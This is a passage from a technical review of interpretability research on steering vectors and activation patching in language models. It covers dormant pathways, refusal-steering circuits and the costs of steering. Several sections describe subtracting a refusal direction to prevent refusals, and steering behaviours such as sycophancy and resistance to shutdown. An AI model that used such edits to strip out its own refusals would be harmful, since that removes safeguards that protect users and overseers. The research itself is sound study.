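The researchers also looked for the route from the edited token to the next state by disabling attention from one token to another in a given layer. In $Q_8$, disabling one such connection in layer 22 removed 94 per cent of the model's preference for the edited state, while no other candidate removed more than 15 per cent. In $D_8$, the same connection also had the largest effect, but disabling it removed only 24 per cent. Disabling four connections together removed an average of 68.7 per cent.

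The stream contained a compact variable in both groups, as the residual-stream view predicts. But noticeably different sets of connections updated that variable in two tasks that differ only in the rule for one bit, as the component view would predict.

### Function vectors and the natural scale

Shih and colleagues then asked whether function vectors, a common kind of steering vector, work in the same way. In the $Q_8$ task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64.3 per cent of new examples, not far below the 80 per cent for the state edit. But the edits themselves differed. The function-vector edit was 2.2 times as large, its cosine similarity with the state edit was only 0.25, and between 6 and 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the state. Later layers might still convert it into a change of state, or it might act on a second copy of the state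 stored elsewhere.

The next experiments used two ordinary language tasks. Qwen2.5-7B turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B translated English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples and then a new word. The correct prompts paired each example word with its proper answer, while the shuffled prompts paired the same answers with the wrong words, such as "dog" with "gato" (cat).

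To build the function vector, the researchers found the attention heads whose outputs most improved the answer when inserted into shuffled prompts, then averaged those heads' outputs over 45 correct prompts. They scaled up the result and added it at the last token of shuffled prompts, after layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama.

If steering recreates the state that the model reaches on a correct prompt, then copying in the real activation from that prompt at the same layer and position should also work. The steering vector should also work when its norm is no larger than that of the natural change, which here is the difference between the correct and shuffled activations at that site.

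Each edit's score is the average gain in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, divided by the gain from a reference edit. The reference edit copies in the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer and again at every later layer. It made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts.

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
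|---|---|---|
| Correct activation at the chosen layer and all later layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Correct activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the natural scale | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, lengthened to match the function vector | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for a different task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
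| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Neither expectation held. At full strength, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Llama, the direction clearly mattered, because no other vector of that length helped much. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the vector for the correct task.

Part of this may come from the choice of layer. If the paper's head labels list the layer first, as is usual, the heads that the vectors come from are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, well after the edits at layer 7 or 8. At those early layers, the last token may contain little about the task even on a correct prompt. Copying its activation would then transfer little, and the natural change would be small. The results do show that the vectors fail to restore what the model normally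 has at that site, but the same vectors might look much less unusual a few layers later. Shih and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model represents the task at another layer or position, spreads it over several activations, or builds it up later.

Another experiment added a vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, to test whether the model quickly turns the vector into a lasting state of its own. For all 14 effective vectors tested across the two models, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. The vector evidently does more than trigger the model's normal process early on.

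A further test ruled out the idea that the vector simply means "give the correct answer". The researchers assigned the answers to arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. The unsteered models usually followed the new assignment, but the steering effect did not swap with it.

The study covers only one task and one layer per model, and the researchers chose both because steering worked well there. The two settings differ in model, task and layer, so we cannot attribute the contrast in the table to the difference between Qwen and Llama. The vectors were also far longer than those in much of the steering literature. Zeng and colleagues, for example, steered character traits with at most 2.5 times the difference in means. There is reason to be suspicious of a vector that works only at 77 times the natural change, but that suspicion doesn't extend to all steering vectors.

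### The dormant-pathway illusion

Patching can mislead, as steering can, although it seems safer because it uses activations that the model produced. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for cases where a researcher patches along a single direction instead of replacing the whole activation.

Their toy network takes a number $x$, turns it into three hidden numbers, and combines these into an output $y$:

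$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and the third hidden number carries it. The first also tracks the input, but the output does not depend on it. The second would affect the output strongly, but it is always 0. Now run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in activations from a run on $x = 5$:

| What the researcher patches | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
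| Nothing | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| First number | $(5, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| Second number | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| Third number | $(1, 0, 5)$ | 5 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(3, 2, 1)$ | 5 |

The patch along $(1, 1, 0)$ splits the difference of 4 in the first number equally between the first and second numbers. The second number becomes 2, a value no input gives it, and this brings the output to 5. Makelov and colleagues call the second number a dormant pathway. We could not tell this patch from one on the third number, which the network normally uses, by looking at the output alone. A steering vector can activate the dormant pathway even more easily, since adding $(0, 2, 0)$ also gives 5.

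They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about which name came first to the stream, and the model relies on it. The researchers trained a direction in the neuron activations of the layer 8 MLP to reverse this information. Patching along it removed 46.7 per cent of the gap between the two names' logits. But patching all of that MLP's neurons widened the gap by 8 per cent, so the MLP does not normally carry the information. When the researchers dropped the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, patching removed only 13.5 per cent of the gap. Dropping that part should have made little difference if the model itself used the direction.

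A direction in the residual stream did much better, removing 140.7 per cent of the gap. A figure above 100 means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. A similar check reduced the figure only to 127.5 per cent. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching directions in the stream is less prone to the illusion. The MLP is especially vulnerable because its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 dimensions of the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect.

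### The reply, and where the dispute stands

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and prefer to call these effects facts about how networks represent information. They argue that even a direction the model uses will usually have a component that later layers ignore, since nothing forces earlier layers to avoid such dimensions.

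They use the toy network as an example. The third hidden number corresponds to the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, which splits into an ignored part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a part that affects the output, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. By their calculation, patching with the second part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test for illusions would therefore reject the direction that the network uses.

This result depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, patching along it gives the full 5. But the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)$ has the same effective part once rescaled, so it passes the test too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and scores better than the good one. The test therefore cannot pick out the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had already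 conceded that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, since rotating the hidden numbers swaps the two directions. They argue that a real model is different because such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream.

The other main objection is that the effect in GPT-2 was weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, and that three contributions of this size would be enough to change the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they too found that patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed far more answers (70 per cent) than patching one in the MLP (4 per cent). Both sides therefore agree on where the information is, but disagree about whether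 the partial effect in the MLP is a dangerous false positive or just a poor score.

The two sides have since moved closer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also listed as an author of the original paper's ICLR 2024 version in the references of *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). Later work mostly accepts that interventions can activate unused pathways and tries to establish when this matters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention take activations outside their natural range. It separates harmless cases from "pernicious" ones, in which the edit activates a hidden pathway or triggers normally dormant behaviour. *Parasite Features* (2026) treats the dormant pathway as a special case of a broader problem, in which a search for a feature exploits accidental relationships between directions.

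There is still no simple test for the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching everything at the same site. This comparison flags the MLP direction in GPT-2 as misleading, because patching it removed 46.7 per cent of the gap, against −8 per cent for patching the whole MLP site. But the stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound also has a larger effect than patching the whole stream, and the whole-stream patch removed 123.6 per cent of the gap. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds hidden pathways to real models, so that researchers know which interventions are misleading and can score methods of detecting them.

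### How refusal steering travels through attention

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced what happens after a refusal vector is added to the residual stream. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B with a difference-in-means vector, adding it at every token to cause refusals and subtracting it to prevent them. A strength of 1 was enough, unlike with the function vectors, so these edits were at the natural scale.

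For each prompt, the researchers compared the steered and unsteered runs and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. Between 8 and 11 per cent of the connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85 per cent of the steering effect. The remaining connections alone recovered almost none of it.

They then blocked different parts of the process and measured how much less successful steering became, averaged over all three models and over both causing and preventing refusal:

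| What the researchers blocked | Loss of steering effect (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Changes in where attention heads look | 8.83 |
| All changes in the values that heads copy | 64.00 |
| Only the vector's direct effect on those values | 47.00 |
| The vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 45.17 |

Refusal steering therefore works mainly by changing what heads copy and what MLPs compute, while the heads still attend to mostly the same tokens. This is probably partly because the experiments add the same vector at every position, which changes all the keys in a similar way. A change common to all the keys cancels in the softmax, apart from the effects of normalisation and position encoding. The effect of an edit at a single position would not cancel in this way.

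In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also compared the difference in means with two vectors trained by different methods. The three vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by about 90 per cent or more. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, whereas a random circuit twice the size recovered less than 10 per cent of the effect. Some of the heads seem to have a recognisable role. For example, in Gemma, the vector's direct contribution through one head in layer 16 favoured words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding".

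Three such different vectors are unlikely to use the same connections by accident. The most likely explanation is that the model already has machinery for refusing and all three vectors engage it. But the researchers compared steered and unsteered runs on the same prompts, and did not check whether ordinary refusals use the same circuit. They also studied only refusal, at one layer per model, and acknowledge that some of the findings may be specific to refusal.

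### Steering where later heads look

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) comes closer to comparing a steered process with the normal one. In one of its stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. When asked where Alice would go to find it, the model should answer Elm Avenue, the old location. If Alice watches the truck move, the right answer is Juniper Lane, the current location.

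In Qwen2.5-14B, heads in roughly layers 29 to 35 respond to whether Alice's belief is out of date, and 26 heads in layers 42 to 46 retrieve the answer. Without any editing, the retrieval heads attend more to the correct location than to the other one. On false-belief stories, where the old location is correct, they gave it 11.5 per cent of their attention and the current location 3.5 per cent.

The researchers computed the average difference between false-belief and true-belief activations after layer 41, then added or subtracted four times that difference at the last token. Subtracting it on false-belief stories made the retrieval heads attend more to the current location than to the old one. Adding it on true-belief stories had the opposite effect. The edit therefore reversed an attention pattern that the model itself uses to distinguish the two kinds of story.

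To measure how much of the change in the answer came from this shift of attention, the researchers kept the edit but restored the 26 heads' original queries. This undid 20.8 per cent of the shift in the answer's logits on false-belief stories and 58.0 per cent on true-belief stories. Restoring the queries of random heads from the same layers undid only 5.2 and 6.7 per cent. In the reverse test, they copied only the altered queries into an unedited run, which reproduced 30.1 and 32.6 per cent of the shift. So the edit works partly through the model's normal method of retrieval, but much of its effect must come through other mechanisms, especially on false-belief stories.

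The effect on the answers was uneven. Adding the direction on true-belief stories reduced accuracy from 92.9 to 64.4 per cent, while a random vector of the same length reduced it to 85.8 per cent. Subtracting the direction on false-belief stories reduced accuracy only slightly, from 96.9 to 94.2 per cent, about as much as the random vector did. The subtraction still moved the logits substantially, by an average of 13.5, but usually not enough to reverse the model's strong initial preference.

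Some of the study's other edits worked at the natural scale. The researchers steered 22 of the heads that respond to out-of-date beliefs by adding a vector to each head's output, with a length equal to the average difference in that output between the two kinds of story. Compared with random vectors, this shifted the answer by 20.9 logits towards the alternative. In Qwen2.5, adding vectors to these heads is equivalent to adding vectors to the stream at several layers. The failure of natural-scale function vectors at one early layer therefore doesn't mean that natural-scale edits have no effect on the model.

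The same operation can also act through different components. Changes in attention patterns accounted for up to 58 per cent of the effect in this study but made little difference to refusal steering. Some of this contrast comes from the methods, since Cheng and colleagues edited every token and Sahin and colleagues edited only the last one.

### Why a working vector may not be the model's own

An edit can work through the model's normal machinery even if the vector differs from any direction the model itself uses. In the toy model with "Sorry" and "Sure", for example, $(7, 0)$ worked exactly as well as the steering vector $(3, 4)$. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is a general problem. For a small edit, the change in the logits is approximately

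$$\Delta o \approx \alpha\, J(x)\, v ,$$

where the matrix $J(x)$ describes how strongly each logit responds to each number in the stream on prompt $x$. If there is some vector $v_0$ for which $J(x)\, v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. So does $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$, which gives infinitely many equivalent steering vectors. In that case, no measurement of the output could reveal which one the model uses.

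The proof covers less than the paper's title suggests. It holds only approximately, and only for small edits. The matrix also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another. Because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, there may be no nonzero vector that leaves every logit exactly unchanged.

The experiments, on five traits such as formality and politeness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, are also less decisive than they look. Adding a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector barely changed a classifier's trait scores for the text. Steering vectors from two different methods produced similar scores, even though their cosine similarity was as low as −0.54. But two vectors with little effect would also produce similar scores, so this comparison is informative only where each vector clearly changed the trait.

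Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the raw next-token logits 54 to 105 per cent as much as the steering vector itself had. These directions therefore affect the model's output, even if the classifiers do not detect the effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one. Geometry explains some of that gap. Two random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so replacing one vector with another of equal length moves the activation about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as adding a perpendicular one. A model equally sensitive to every direction would therefore give a ratio of about 0.71, and the ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. Those for Llama were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, which is better evidence that some directions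 matter less than others.

A weaker version of the argument is still convincing. Cheng and colleagues' three refusal vectors all worked but pointed in different directions, so a vector's success does not show that it is the model's own refusal direction. Their similarities may be more informative. The researchers could set 85 to 96 per cent of the vectors' entries to zero and keep most of the steering effect, and the entries that mattered most overlapped between the three vectors far more than expected by chance.

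### What each view can claim

Proponents of the residual-stream view can claim that a direction in the stream is sometimes a variable the model computes with. The state-tracking experiment establishes this for a fine-tuned model, because the edited value had the right consequences under different moves. The refusal and theory-of-mind results make it plausible that steering often uses mechanisms the model already has. But a changed output is not enough to show this for a new vector, since function vectors and dormant pathways can also produce the intended answer. The evidence is much stronger if the edit works at the natural scale and later components respond to it as they do on unedited prompts.

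Proponents of the component view can claim that a direction explains a behaviour only together with the components that read it. Those components ranged from a single attention connection in $Q_8$ to a broad mixture of value vectors and MLPs for refusal. The clearest evidence of unnatural edits comes from two function vectors added at early layers, which is too little to conclude that steering is generally artificial. The variety of routes also does not count against a shared variable, since the model stored the state in one or two dimensions of the residual stream in both $Q_8$ and $D_8$.

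## Do results from one layer and one task carry over?

Many of the experiments so far edited a single model at a layer that the researchers chose because steering worked there. The universal form of the residual-stream view requires such results to also hold for other behaviours, token positions, layers and models. Several studies have tested this and reported many failures, which are harder to interpret than successes. A success shows that at least one vector works at that site, but after a failure, a better vector, a different site or another strength might still have worked. How much a failure counts against the view therefore depends on how many of these alternatives the researchers tried.

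### Two behaviours in the same model

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared two behaviours in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. When a user asks for JSON, a common data format, this model always wraps it in a code fence, a pair of markers that tell software to display text as code. The researchers built a direction against the fence from two rows of the unembedding matrix,

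$$d = \frac{w_{\text{brace}} - w_{\text{fence}}}{\lVert w_{\text{brace}} - w_{\text{fence}} \rVert},$$

where $w_{\text{brace}}$ is the row for the opening brace that starts clean JSON and $w_{\text{fence}}$ the row for the fence marker. Adding $d$ to the stream at layers 20 to 25, with a strength of 3.5, removed the fence on 100 per cent of queries. The answers remained valid JSON and arithmetically correct. None of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect on the fence. The position of the stream along $d$ also separated runs that would produce a fence from runs that would not, so one vector both detected the behaviour and controlled it.

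This success is less surprising than it sounds, because $d$ by construction raises the brace's logit relative to the fence's, and the edit covers the last six layers, where little computation remains. The edit may work much like the last-layer vector for mathematics, which mainly made the word "To" more likely. A direction computed from activations with and without fences was nearly perpendicular to $d$.

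The other behaviour was answering questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. Gemma made up an answer about 70 per cent of the time, even though its activations distinguished invented entities from real ones perfectly. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe reached an AUC of 1.000, which means that it scored every invented entity higher than every real one. (The set had 50 of each.)

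Galeone and colleagues built two detecting directions. One was the difference in means between invented and real entities. The other was the average unembedding row of five cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average row of five confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". They built a refusal direction the same way, from four words like "cannot" and four like "Yes".

Adding the difference in means made the model fabricate more. The researchers suggest that this difference had captured differences in prompt structure. The detector built from opening words did better than the paper's title implies. At a strength of 15, it reduced fabrication from about 70 to about 40 per cent and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real entities.

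The detector built from words had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the refusal direction, an angle of about 83 degrees, while the difference in means had a similarity of −0.06. Two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.02. Galeone and colleagues found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and almost identical values in Gemma before and after instruction tuning. They take this consistency as a sign that the small positive value is a real property of language models.

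There is a simpler explanation for it. The word lists overlap, and the researchers used the same lists in every model. "I" is on the cautious list and the refusing list, "The" is on the confident list and the complying list, and "It" is on the cautious list and the complying list. If the rows for different words were all perpendicular and equally long, the shared words alone would give

$$\cos = \frac{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20} - \tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{10}{25}}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{16}}} \approx 0.11 .$$

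This estimate is rough because real rows are not perpendicular, but it comes close to the reported value without assuming anything about what the model has learned.

The angle between the detector and the controlling direction is also a poor guide to whether steering will work. Galeone and colleagues found that the similarity between a detector computed from activations and the controlling direction was near chance for both code fences and invented entities, although steering removed the fences completely. The apparent alignment for fences came from using the same vector in both roles. Detection is also not tied to one direction, since the two detectors for invented entities both worked almost perfectly but had a similarity of only 0.11. The behaviours differed in how well the controlling direction could detect them. Its AUC was about 1 for fences, but the refusal direction reached only about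 0.7 for invented entities. With just two behaviours, we cannot tell whether this difference would hold more generally.

The researchers then tried to combine detection and control by rotating the word-based detector 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 per cent on new questions with obviously invented names, and from 13 to 60 per cent on questions about plausible inventions, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora. The edit caused one false refusal on 55 real questions. This test did not include the unrotated detector, so the rotation itself may have contributed nothing. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the unrotated detector produced 17 refusals, the rotated version 18, and the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detector 16.

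These results show that a recipe can succeed on one behaviour and fail on another in the same model, but a poor vector might explain the failure. Galeone and colleagues tried five versions of the vector for each behaviour and acknowledge that an untested one might not fit the pattern.

### A readable direction that did not change bets

Walsh and Barkett (2026) report a clearer failure in *Representation Without Control*. They studied the realisation effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, and less after a loss they have settled. They computed a difference-in-means direction between settled and open outcomes from 756 pairs of prompts, at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The settled version scored higher along this direction 91 per cent of the time on another 756 pairs, and 81 per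 cent of the time on the casino and finance prompts they later used for steering.

They then added the direction at the last token while the model chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk between 1 and 5. The median change was zero for both answers at every strength. The mean bet rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled" and by 12 francs when they steered towards "open". A vector that controlled risk-taking should have moved the bets in opposite directions.

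Weak edits are probably not the whole explanation. The settled and open versions of the betting prompts differed by an average of 137 along the direction, and the strongest edit was 150. If both figures use the same unit vector, that edit was slightly larger than the natural difference. The choice of site and vector is harder to defend, because Walsh and Barkett tried only one layer, one token position and one vector, and they say another configuration might work.

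A check on the vector also gave little reassurance. When the researchers asked the model directly whether an outcome was settled, a similar vector raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Some of these prompts accidentally contained the instructions twice, which makes the check even less reliable.

Alternatively, the model's bets may not depend on whether a loss is settled, in which case we would expect steering to fail even with a perfect vector for "settled". Within pairs of prompts, a larger difference along the direction did not go with a larger difference in the bet (the correlation was 0.07). Like the probes that detected sycophancy well but steered it poorly, the experiment is good evidence that a property can be readable without governing a behaviour, but weak evidence that no direction in the stream governs betting.

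### One token position or many

A researcher who edits only one token may be unable to reach even the right kind of information. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026), listed on the 2026 site of the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested this with prompts that give five examples of a task and then a new item. One task changes "cat" to "CAT", and another changes it to "cat cat". The model, Llama 3.2 3B, was at least 96 per cent accurate on each of the eight tasks.

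The researchers tried to move a task from one prompt to another. They averaged the residual stream vector at one position over ten prompts for the first task, then put this average at the same position in a prompt for the second task. They tried this at the last token of the examples and at the first token of the new item, in all 28 layers. The model switched tasks in 0 per cent of cases. Yet a simple classifier identified which of the eight tasks the prompt was about from the last example token, with 100 per cent accuracy from layer 4 onwards.

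Replacing the vectors at every token of the examples worked much better. At layer 8, this made the model write the new word in capitals in 96 per cent of 50 prompts whose examples called for repeating it. Replacing only the answers in the examples was almost as effective, while replacing only the inputs had no effect:

| Replaced at layer 8 | Switched to capitals (per cent) |
|---|---|
| All tokens in the examples | 96 |
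| Answers only | 94 |
| Inputs only | 0 |

The prompts had about 19 answer tokens, and transferring the task required changing nearly all of them. Averaged over three pairs of tasks, replacing ten at random transferred the task in 10 per cent of cases, and replacing all of them did so in 90 per cent. The information that affects the output need not all be at one position, and here the examples evidently reinforce one another. The successful edit replaces about 58,000 numbers, so, like a swap of the whole stream, it is far larger than ordinary steering.

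Success also depended on the layer. With all the example tokens, it was 15 per cent at layer 4, 96 per cent at layer 8, 30 per cent at layer 12 and 10 per cent at layer 16. This fits the two-token model, where patching the country stopped working once a head had copied it to the next position. By layer 16, the information about the task has probably moved from the examples to later tokens.

The 96 per cent figure is for one of the most favourable pairs of tasks. Over all 56 ordered pairs, the average was between 12 and 17 per cent, depending on which of the paper's results one uses, and only seven pairs reached 50 per cent. Transfer seems to depend crucially on the format of the answer. Adding a full stop to the answers in one version of the capitals task prevented any transfer between the two versions. In four small models, success on the original pair ranged from 40 to 90 per cent, with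 ten prompts per model.

Cheng and Zhang tested two positions throughout the network, so a poor choice of layer can't explain their results at those positions. The strength of the intervention is not much of a concern either, because they inserted averages of real activations. The multi-position result confirms that the method can change which task the model performs when it is applied at the right site.

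Failure at two positions does not rule out a better single position, because the last token of the prompt, where function vectors act, was not tested. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also reports vectors that transfer a task to another instance of a model without the full prompt.

Cheng and Zhang also tested necessity by adding random noise. Noise at the last example token did not reduce accuracy, while noise at the first token of the new item, in layers 0 to 14, cut the model's accuracy by 53 to 100 per cent. They conclude that the position of the new item is necessary for the task, but this token is part of the word that the model has to transform, so noise there would ruin the answer even if the token held no information about the task.

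### Edits that fade

An added vector, or at least its effect, has to last until the model produces its answer. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked what happened to one. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes could predict these ratings from activations while the model was only reading. At layer 9, the probes' typical error was about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

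The researchers steered the model with the probes' weight vectors. Adding the "happiness" vector at one layer did not change the ratings. Probes at later layers detected the edit at first, but the effect disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted through to the output, and the ratings changed.

Bigelow and colleagues explain the fading as self-repair, in which later layers correct the disturbance. That is possible, but the probes cannot establish it. An added vector stays in the running sum unless later components write something that cancels it. Suppose a researcher adds $(3, 0)$ at one layer, where the probe reads the first number, and a few layers later the probe reads the second number. The later probe registers no change, although $(3, 0)$ is still in the stream. In that case, the effect would have faded because the model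 never converted the edit into the form that later layers use.

Steering at eight layers also adds eight vectors, so the total edit is larger. Bigelow and colleagues do not report a comparison with a single-layer edit of the same total size. However, in another experiment, activation capping along the assistant axis also had a useful effect only when the researchers applied it at several layers.

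We know a poor vector was at least partly responsible here, because the researchers also steered with a difference in means, which worked at a single layer. This method changed the intended rating less than the probe vectors did at their best, but it also affected other emotions less. A researcher who had tried only probe weights might have wrongly concluded that the layer was unsuitable.

### From one model to another

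*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test across models. It covers up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks such as antonyms, capital cities and translation. Two of its methods edit the residual stream. One adds function vectors to the stream. The other takes the whole stream vector from a prompt with examples, called a task vector, and uses it to replace the stream vector in a prompt without examples.

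The researchers compared each method with giving the model five examples. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which steering reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

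The search for the best function vector covered every layer, eight strengths from 0.5 to 64, and eight numbers of heads from 2 to 1,024, or about 2,000 settings for a model with 32 layers. The table shows the best score from this search, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would on new data. Even so, in 24 per cent of combinations, function vectors failed to reach half the accuracy achieved with examples.

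The failures followed no simple pattern. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. The researchers tested task vectors on seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, and all seven responded reasonably well, so small models may exaggerate the problem for that method. Training a model to follow instructions tended to improve results with function vectors and worsen them with task vectors. Differences in architecture, such as the number of layers or heads, did not explain the variation.

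The results also fit poorly with a simple version of the component view. Function vectors are based on the idea that a few heads carry a task. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and kept improving up to 512. Translation from English also needed many heads, while translation into English and most of the other tasks worked best with relatively few.

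Of the studies here, the one by Da Silva and colleagues does the most to rule out a poor choice of layer or strength as the explanation for failure. It cannot rule out a poor vector, because both methods extract the vector from examples in a fixed way. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for mathematics by reinforcement learning, and their results suggest that direct training can find useful vectors at many layers. Edits at several layers or positions might also have worked. No experiment can try every vector, so a supporter of the universal view could attribute any failure to not having found the right one. But the view would then predict very little about whether a given steering method will work on a new model.

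The best layer and edit strength also vary among models that do respond. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) searched for the best layers for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and resistance to being shut down. The best layers were between 35 and 52 per cent of the way through the network in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but between 63 and 70 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. Galeone and colleagues needed an edit strength of about 21 per cent of the length of a typical activation in Gemma 2 2B, but only 2 per cent in a small Qwen model. The larger Gemma 2 9B resisted the same intervention.

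### What steering costs

A vector may change the intended behaviour in a new model and still be useless because it damages everything else. Raj measured this trade-off for contrastive activation addition. He first chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most. He then chose the strength that gave the largest change without too much loss on three tests: MMLU, the ARC-Challenge science questions and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. If $\Delta A_k(\alpha)$ is the change in accuracy on test $k$ at strength $\alpha$, the rule was

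$$\min_k\ \mathrm{LCB}_{95}\big[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\big] \ge -\varepsilon ,$$

where $\mathrm{LCB}_{95}$ is the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Finally, he fixed the layer and strength and repeated the measurements on new questions.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering (more or less of the behaviour) gave 56 cases for each permitted loss. With a permitted loss of 1 point, only 24 cases had a steering strength that satisfied the rule. On new questions, 23 of these 24 edits still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the permitted loss. All 9 also changed the behaviour, so 37.5 per cent passed both tests. At 3 points, 40 of 55 edits passed both (72.7 per cent), and at 5 points, 43 of 56 did (76.8 per cent).

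The averages don't show the differences between models. At 1 point, 4 of 5 edits passed both tests in Mistral, compared with 0 of 3 in Llama 2. At 3 points, Mistral had the lowest pass rate (8 of 14) and Qwen2.5 had the highest (12 of 14).

The 1-point results probably overstate the damage, because the rule is strict for tests of this size. Suppose an edit changes 4 per cent of the answers on a test with 1,500 questions, correcting half of them and making the other half wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the confidence interval is about −1.01 points, so the edit fails. Raj acknowledges that low survival at 1 point may partly reflect statistical uncertainty.

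Steering had a modest effect on behaviour. Across all the edits, it moved the probability of the chosen answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction on new questions. Model averages ranged from 8.1 points in Qwen2.5 to 16.8 in Llama 2. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Abilities that the rule did not protect declined more. With a permitted loss of 3 points, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematical word problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, though the test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by an average of 6.6 per cent, and stronger edits generally raised it more.

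Steering can also affect related behaviours. In the story experiment, steering towards sadness raised anger ratings and lowered happiness ratings. Raj tested whether the similarity between two steering vectors could predict such side effects. Similarity weakly predicted their direction, with a correlation of 0.29 over 1,176 measurements, but was almost useless for predicting their size.

These losses of ability might have been smaller with other settings. Raj chose the layer before measuring any loss, so steering at a slightly less effective layer may have done less damage. He also used only one method of building vectors. His results rule out a badly chosen strength, within the range he searched, as the explanation for the losses, but they do not show how small the losses could be while still changing these behaviours.

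Success also depended on how he measured the behaviour. Vectors for sycophancy built from questions about politics or about language research usually worked in the intended direction on the other subject. Among the cases that had clearly worked on the original subject, the median edit kept 46.5 per cent of its effect. A harder test was to let the models write freely. A judge model scored their replies from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour, with these averages:

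| Behaviour | Steered towards less | Not steered | Steered towards more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
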